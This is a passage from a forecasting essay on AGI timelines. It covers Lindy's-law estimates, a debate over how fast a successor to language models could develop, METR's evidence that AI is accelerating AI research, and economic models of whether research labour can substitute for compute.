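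An advance as big as the transformer also might not be the one AGI needs. If only half of such advances were the right kind, the 25% chance within three years would drop to 12.5%.

Alexander considers the rule an upper bound on the wait. Good ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but fields also attract more researchers, and he thinks the two effects roughly cancel out. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI itself may speed up the search (covered in the next section). But if people tend to ask when the next paradigm will arrive just after an exciting one, they are asking early in the gap, and the rule makes the remaining wait look too short.

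### Testing the rule on Alexander's own list

In 2009, 42 years after the 1967 entry, the formula gave a 1/43 chance, or about 2%, of an advance within a year. The next entry on the list is from 2010.

The rule did just as badly near the start of the same gap. In 1968, one year after the landmark, it gave a 1/43 chance, also about 2%, of waiting at least another 42 years, which is how long the wait lasted. Only a forecaster who applied it halfway through, in 1988, would have got 2010 as the middle estimate. The rule did less badly on the later gaps because they were shorter. A year before each of the 2017, 2022 and 2024 entries, it gave a 14%, 20% and 50% chance of an advance within a year.

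The bad result for 2009 alone isn't a fair reason to reject the rule. In any gap, its middle estimate is too early during the first half and too late during the second, so testing it in a year near either end guarantees a bad result. For the same reason, past gaps aren't evidence for the rule. It would fit the gaps between volcanic eruptions in the same way, because it contains no information about AI.

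People who followed AI in 2009 had such information. Nvidia had opened its graphics chips to general-purpose computing three years earlier, ImageNet had just appeared, and Hinton's group had taken the lead on a speech benchmark. Anyone who knew this had good reason to put the chance of an advance above 2%. Lindy's law is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows only the dates, but a forecaster should be ready to move far from it. The 2009 case is also a reason not to treat a long drought as a sign that it will continue.

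The dates are open to question because they mark different stages of an idea's development. We date the transformer from 2017, when researchers first described it, but deep learning from 2010, roughly when it began to succeed, and chatbots from 2022, when they reached the public. If we instead date deep learning from 1970, when Linnainmaa described backpropagation, 56 years have passed, and the 25% point moves from five years to nineteen.

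Alexander's date is better for predicting when the next approach will take off, because deep learning took off around 2010. But an estimate based on that date already includes the years when deep learning was obscure. An estimate based on 2017 leaves them out, so it needs a separate figure for how long the new idea would take to become useful.

### Does the compute for a new idea already exist?

Alexander thinks the second wait would be short. He says that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and "we've already scaled up". If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, he thinks any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly train a model the size of a human brain.

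A rough calculation supports him on the amount of compute. Bouchard cites a common estimate that a brain performs about 10¹⁸ operations per second. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025, which equals about three years of brain activity. With fivefold growth a year, a run in 2026 would equal about 16 years. However, estimates of the brain's computation vary enormously, and Bouchard mentions much higher ones. Laboratories also have compute available for experiments, since research and development already accounts for most of AI companies' spending on compute, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

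A new idea might not get any of this compute. Bouchard points out that most researchers with an unproven idea can't use a machine of that size, and suspects that whoever has written the crucial paper can't get funding for it. Alexander agrees that the big laboratories won't risk pursuing other paradigms while language models keep improving, but he expects this to change as soon as the models stop improving. After "a few months of confusion", he thinks, the laboratories would try the proposals they already had until one worked, and scaling would continue. He therefore thinks extending current trends is the best forecast even if language models hit a limit.

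A few months is much faster than anything similar in the past. In the four cases in the previous section's last table, the idea first took the lead two to seven years after its last major requirement arrived. Diffusion models needed a simpler error measure, which more chips would not have supplied. A new paradigm might also need data that nobody has collected, or run badly on chips designed for transformers. More people and money could shorten the search, but Alexander gives no example of a field that changed its basic method in months.

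His argument is stronger against the longest lags. Backpropagation was published in 1970, decades before computers were fast enough to make it useful. An idea published today would not have that delay unless it needed far more compute than language models do.

### The exchange between Bouchard and Byrnes

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied to Bouchard's post. Like Bouchard, he doubts that language models will become AGI, so the two mainly disagreed about how fast the models' successor could develop.

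Byrnes told Bouchard that in 2018 the paradigm behind language models amounted to little more than a paper or two. Within seven years, people had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, researchers had written 40,000 papers about it, and its programs could pass almost any written exam. Anyone who predicted this in 2018 would have sounded absurd. Byrnes thought the next paradigm could develop even faster, because researchers now have far more compute, better software and many experts in running programs across thousands of chips.

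Another commenter, titotal, objected that much of this software was designed for the current paradigm, and that someone in 2020 could equally have argued that all the engineering behind Google's search engine would make language models easy to build. Byrnes replied that some tools from that earlier period did help, such as software for managing programs on large groups of computers. Bouchard accepted this for general-purpose tools but doubted that software written for deep learning would be much use outside it.

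Bouchard's main reply was that language models had not become AGI in those seven years. People who expected them to do so usually thought it would take another two to seven years, for a total of nine to fourteen. If language models will never become AGI, their history shows only that a lot can happen in seven years, which Bouchard had never denied.

This is a good objection to treating 2018 to 2025 as an example of the whole journey. But Byrnes was only trying to show that seven years was not a ridiculous guess. He said he would start from roughly even odds that a new paradigm would take seven years or less, and would not have replied if Bouchard had put the chance at under 20%. Bouchard had not given a figure for this step and explained that the claim rested on intuition. Bouchard wrote that the answer depended on which examples one picked, and that perhaps none of them was apt.

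Among the eight successful ideas in the earlier table, the transformer had the shortest lag and backpropagation the second longest. Two of the eight (25%), the transformer and diffusion models, took the lead within seven years of their first description. That rate is probably too high for a new idea, because it counts only ideas that succeeded. It is too low if recent ideas really do become useful faster, and don't just appear to because the slower ones haven't succeeded yet. Either way, the record gives little support to a 50% chance, and less to "extremely unlikely".

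Bouchard also mentioned two plans for reaching AGI by other routes, both published in 2022. LeCun said in 2024 that his plan would take "at least a decade and probably much more", which means at least 12 years from publication. Sutton gave a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030, eight years after he published his plan, though Bouchard was not sure whether that meant building AGI. Researchers have reason to be hopeful about their own plans, so these estimates are signs that even hopeful people expect a long wait.

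Late in the discussion, it turned out that the two were measuring from different starting points. Byrnes agreed that an approach needs far more than seven years to get from its first obscure paper to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. But he thought it could get there quickly from its last obscure paper, after which the results are too impressive to ignore. He pointed out that many alternatives to language models had been in development for years or decades and were still obscure because they did not do anything impressive yet, and the right one might be among them.

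Bouchard's 41 years are consistent with Byrnes's version, because nearly all of them came before AlexNet, when most people could ignore deep networks, and progress afterwards was fast. But nobody can tell which obscure paper is the last until the impressive results arrive, so Byrnes's version is more useful as a warning that there may be little notice than as a way to estimate a date.

### How much the earlier cases help with each wait

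The historical cases are almost no help in estimating how long a new idea would take to appear, because each starts with an idea already in print. A forecaster could instead use Lindy's law, or Potter's finding that most inventions appear fairly soon after they become possible, but nobody knows whether the idea AGI needs is possible yet.

The first wait may also be over. On January 1, 2018, Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023, and that someone had already written the key paper. He now says language models and the 2017 transformer paper proved him right, though he admits he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be language models. One success is weak evidence, but it shows that a forecaster can say something sensible about timing without knowing which idea will succeed.

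The cases are most informative about the second wait, which ranged from less than a year to 54 years for the eight successes. An idea that has already gone years without success is not necessarily close to it. Six of the eight were still behind their rivals ten years after someone first stated them, and the typical one then needed another 21 years to take the lead. Of those six, only the LSTM did so within the next seven years.

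These figures are about single ideas, but AGI may need only one of many candidates to succeed. If 20 suitable ideas are already in print, and each has an independent 5% chance of taking off within seven years, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With only two such ideas, it is about 10%. Nobody knows how many suitable ideas there are, and their chances may not be independent, because a shared obstacle, such as a lack of funding for anything unusual, could hold them all back. This uncertainty is at least as large as the uncertainty about the lag itself.

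The third wait has usually been short, at least in the first field to adopt an idea. Seven of the eight ideas came into wide use in some field within about two years of taking the lead there, while mixture of experts took about seven years. These waits were much shorter than Brooks's 20 years for software, mainly because the first users were often researchers or technology companies, who could switch quickly. His figure may be more realistic for hospitals and factories.

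None of the cases shows how long a method takes to become AGI after it overtakes the alternatives. The transformer beat its rivals at translation in 2017, and nine years later experts still disagree about whether it can lead to AGI. A new idea could overtake the transformer in 2035 and still need years of development. A forecast based on past lags therefore gives a date for the next change of method, and AGI could come much later.

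## Would automated AI research shorten the wait?

People did almost all the research behind the lags described in earlier sections. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and if they can find and test ideas much faster than people, those lags may be a poor guide to the next one. But faster thinking shortens the search for an idea much more than it shortens the wait for a large training run.

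### How far automation has gone

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, compute and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

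The public part of the case relies on an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, but other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

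Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). That analysis would have been the most useful part for estimating future lags.

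In August, Anthropic's public position was that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In early November, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Meeting the threshold requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI doing the research as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

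A second METR report that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), measured time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR originally found this length doubling every four months for the best models, and that its update shows some abilities still improving exponentially. The doubling time is more reliable than the hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different assumptions changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

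Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Data from inside other companies also suggests that benchmarks overstate what the models can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from benchmarks with the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

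AI is already speeding up AI research, probably by a lot, but the best evidence concerns work with a clear measure of success. In a small experiment reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. Researchers can check whether a program runs faster by timing it, but finding out whether a new kind of network will eventually beat the transformer takes much longer.

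### Proofs and training methods

A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. If roads between three towns would cost 1, 2 and 3, the tree consists of the roads costing 1 and 2. For decades computer scientists looked for a method that finds this tree in time proportional to the number of possible links, without making random choices. Their best method came extremely close, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

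Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, solved the problem on November 23. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. They themselves verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. By the start of December, others were building on the result. One paper showed that 944 comparisons per possible link are always enough. Bosagh Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, cut this to 5.824 and proved that some networks need more than 1.641, whatever the method.

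Results like this can spread within days because checking a proof does not require repeating the search that led to it. A reader or a program can confirm that each step follows from the ones before, and a program can do this even if no person understands the proof. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), when OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on one day in October, some came with computer-checked proofs, yet apparently nobody had understood more than a few of them.

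With a proof, researchers can state an idea and show that it works on the same date, but the proof doesn't show that anyone will find the idea useful. The older spanning-tree method was slower than the ideal by a factor of less than 5 for any network a computer could store, so the new one may never be noticeably faster in practice.

There is no comparable proof that a new training method will beat the transformer at 10²⁶ FLOP. Someone has to train models with it to find out. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, and if a new method's advantage does too, small runs may miss most of its value. AI can write and debug the programs in hours instead of days, but the tests still need chips, electricity and clean data, as O'Shei (2026) points out in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*.

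Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found ways to cut a language model's training time by 1%. Engineers could confirm this quickly because the model did the same calculations in less time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent acceleration in AI was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. If automated research follows the same pattern, it will speed up efficiency improvements before it speeds up the search for a new paradigm.

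### How much time faster thinking saves

Suppose an advance takes five years, and researchers spend one of them thinking and programming and the other four waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking and programming ten times faster, the total becomes 1/10 + 4 = 4.1 years. The table shows how the result changes with the split.

| Thinking | Waiting | Total if thinking is 10 times faster | Total if thinking is 100 times faster | Largest possible speed-up |
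|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 years | 4.1 years | 4.01 years | 1.25× |
| 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 2.75 years | 2.53 years | 2× |
| 4 years | 1 year | 1.4 years | 1.04 years | 5× |
| 4.75 years | 3 months | 9 months | 4 months | 20× |

The last column shows the speed-up if thinking took no time. It depends only on the share of time spent waiting, so even a forecaster who expects very fast AI researchers has to estimate that share.

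METR's figures allow a rough check. If progress at Anthropic has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If the waiting hasn't changed, thinking must previously have taken at least 44% of the time, which would rule out a split of one year of thinking to four of waiting. In a related argument, Linch (2026) concludes in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI must have far more than doubled the speed of the research work itself, since it did not supply more chips.

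But Anthropic's recent progress came from improving language models, and METR measured it with benchmarks. An idea that needs new data or a very large first test could involve much more waiting. The calculation also assumes that AI wouldn't shorten the waiting, which is too pessimistic if AI can design better experiments.

### Can research labour replace compute?

Economists study the same problem by asking how far a laboratory could make up for a shortage of compute with more researchers, human or artificial. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, used a standard formula for how a business combines equipment and workers:

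output = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Here K is computing power, L is the number of researchers, and A covers everything else that affects productivity. Ten times as many researchers would multiply output by 10^0.8, or about 6.3, while ten times as much compute would multiply it by only 1.6.

The exponents, 0.2 for compute and 0.8 for labour, come from data on pay rather than from AI experiments. In this formula, a business that spends its money well pays workers a share of the value it adds equal to the exponent on labour. American research and development organizations pay employees about 80% of the value they add, so that exponent is 0.8. The formula also fitted several decades of papers and patents quite well. The number of papers and patents doubles about every ten years while compute doubles about every two, which is what an exponent of 0.2 predicts from compute growth alone.

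This is weak evidence about modern AI laboratories. Progress on AI benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than papers did. Douglas and Verstyuk also assumed that AI used a constant share of all computing power, although they thought the share had grown recently. AI companies spend heavily on chips, so the exponent on compute is probably higher for them. If it were 0.6, ten times more researchers would multiply output by only 2.5.

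The formula also assumes that enough extra researchers can make up for any shortage of compute. Whether they can is the most important question, and Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the answer in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used a more flexible formula that includes σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a firm will use σ% more compute per employee. Labour and compute can largely replace each other if σ is above 1, but if it is below 1, each is of limited use without more of the other.

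The next table applies their formula to a laboratory that adds researchers but no compute, giving the two inputs equal weight.

| σ | Research effort with 10 times more labour | With 1,000 times more labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 330× |
| 1 (the value Douglas and Verstyuk assume) | 3.2× | 32× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 0 | No gain | No gain |

Whitfill and Wu collected estimates of staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. That gave them 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. They estimated σ at 2.58 with their first model and −0.10 with their second. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two estimates are in the top and bottom rows of the table.

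The models differ in their inputs. In the first, the input is raw compute, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Firms responded by buying far more of it per employee, as one would expect if it can replace labour. In the second, the input is experiments close to the size of the largest AI models. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while those AI models become 100 times bigger, each experiment costs ten times more. On this measure, firms spent a growing share of their money on the input that was getting more expensive, which suggests they could not manage without it.

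The second model better describes ideas whose value becomes clear only at scale, but its data is worse. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments each firm could run, which is the quantity they were using the model to study. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the equation, so the close fit is partly automatic. The estimate near zero is therefore not strong evidence of a bottleneck.

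The choice of model still matters a lot. If σ is below 1, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could cause runaway progress only if each improvement made the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think that condition is implausible, since human researchers alone could then have caused runaway progress. If σ is above 1, runaway progress is possible even if ideas become somewhat harder to find.

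Newer work has not settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI could take over more research tasks from people, but deliberately leaves out shortages of compute. Forecasters still disagree. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

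### Ways to reduce the waiting

AI researchers could get more out of the same chips by running smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full result, a laboratory can run 1,000 tests with the computing power of one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu allow for this, but point out that a fixed saving does not change whether runaway progress is possible. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

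Choosing experiments better might save more time. Suppose the four years of waiting in the first example consist of eight six-month experiments, seven of which fail. If better judgement avoids four of the failures, the waiting falls to two years and the total to 2.1 years. Making thinking 100 times faster instead of ten times saves only about a month. However, choosing a research direction is the kind of task on which AI has improved least, partly because it takes so long to find out whether the choice was right.

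AI can also retest old ideas. Hardly anyone does this now, as gwern pointed out, but it takes little effort once an AI system can rebuild an old method from its paper. The LSTM runs by Gundlach and colleagues each used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP but were enough to show the transformer's advantage growing. With 100 runs of that size per idea, a lab could test 10,000 old ideas using 10²³ FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train GPT-3.

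A search like this could shorten the lag a lot for ideas that show promise in small runs. Diffusion models might have benefited, since the two changes that made them competitive in 2020 improved results on small photographs. The search would have done little for backpropagation in the 1970s, when computers were far too slow and there was no ImageNet to train on. The AI system could also reject a good idea that needs one more technique to work, unless it also finds that technique.
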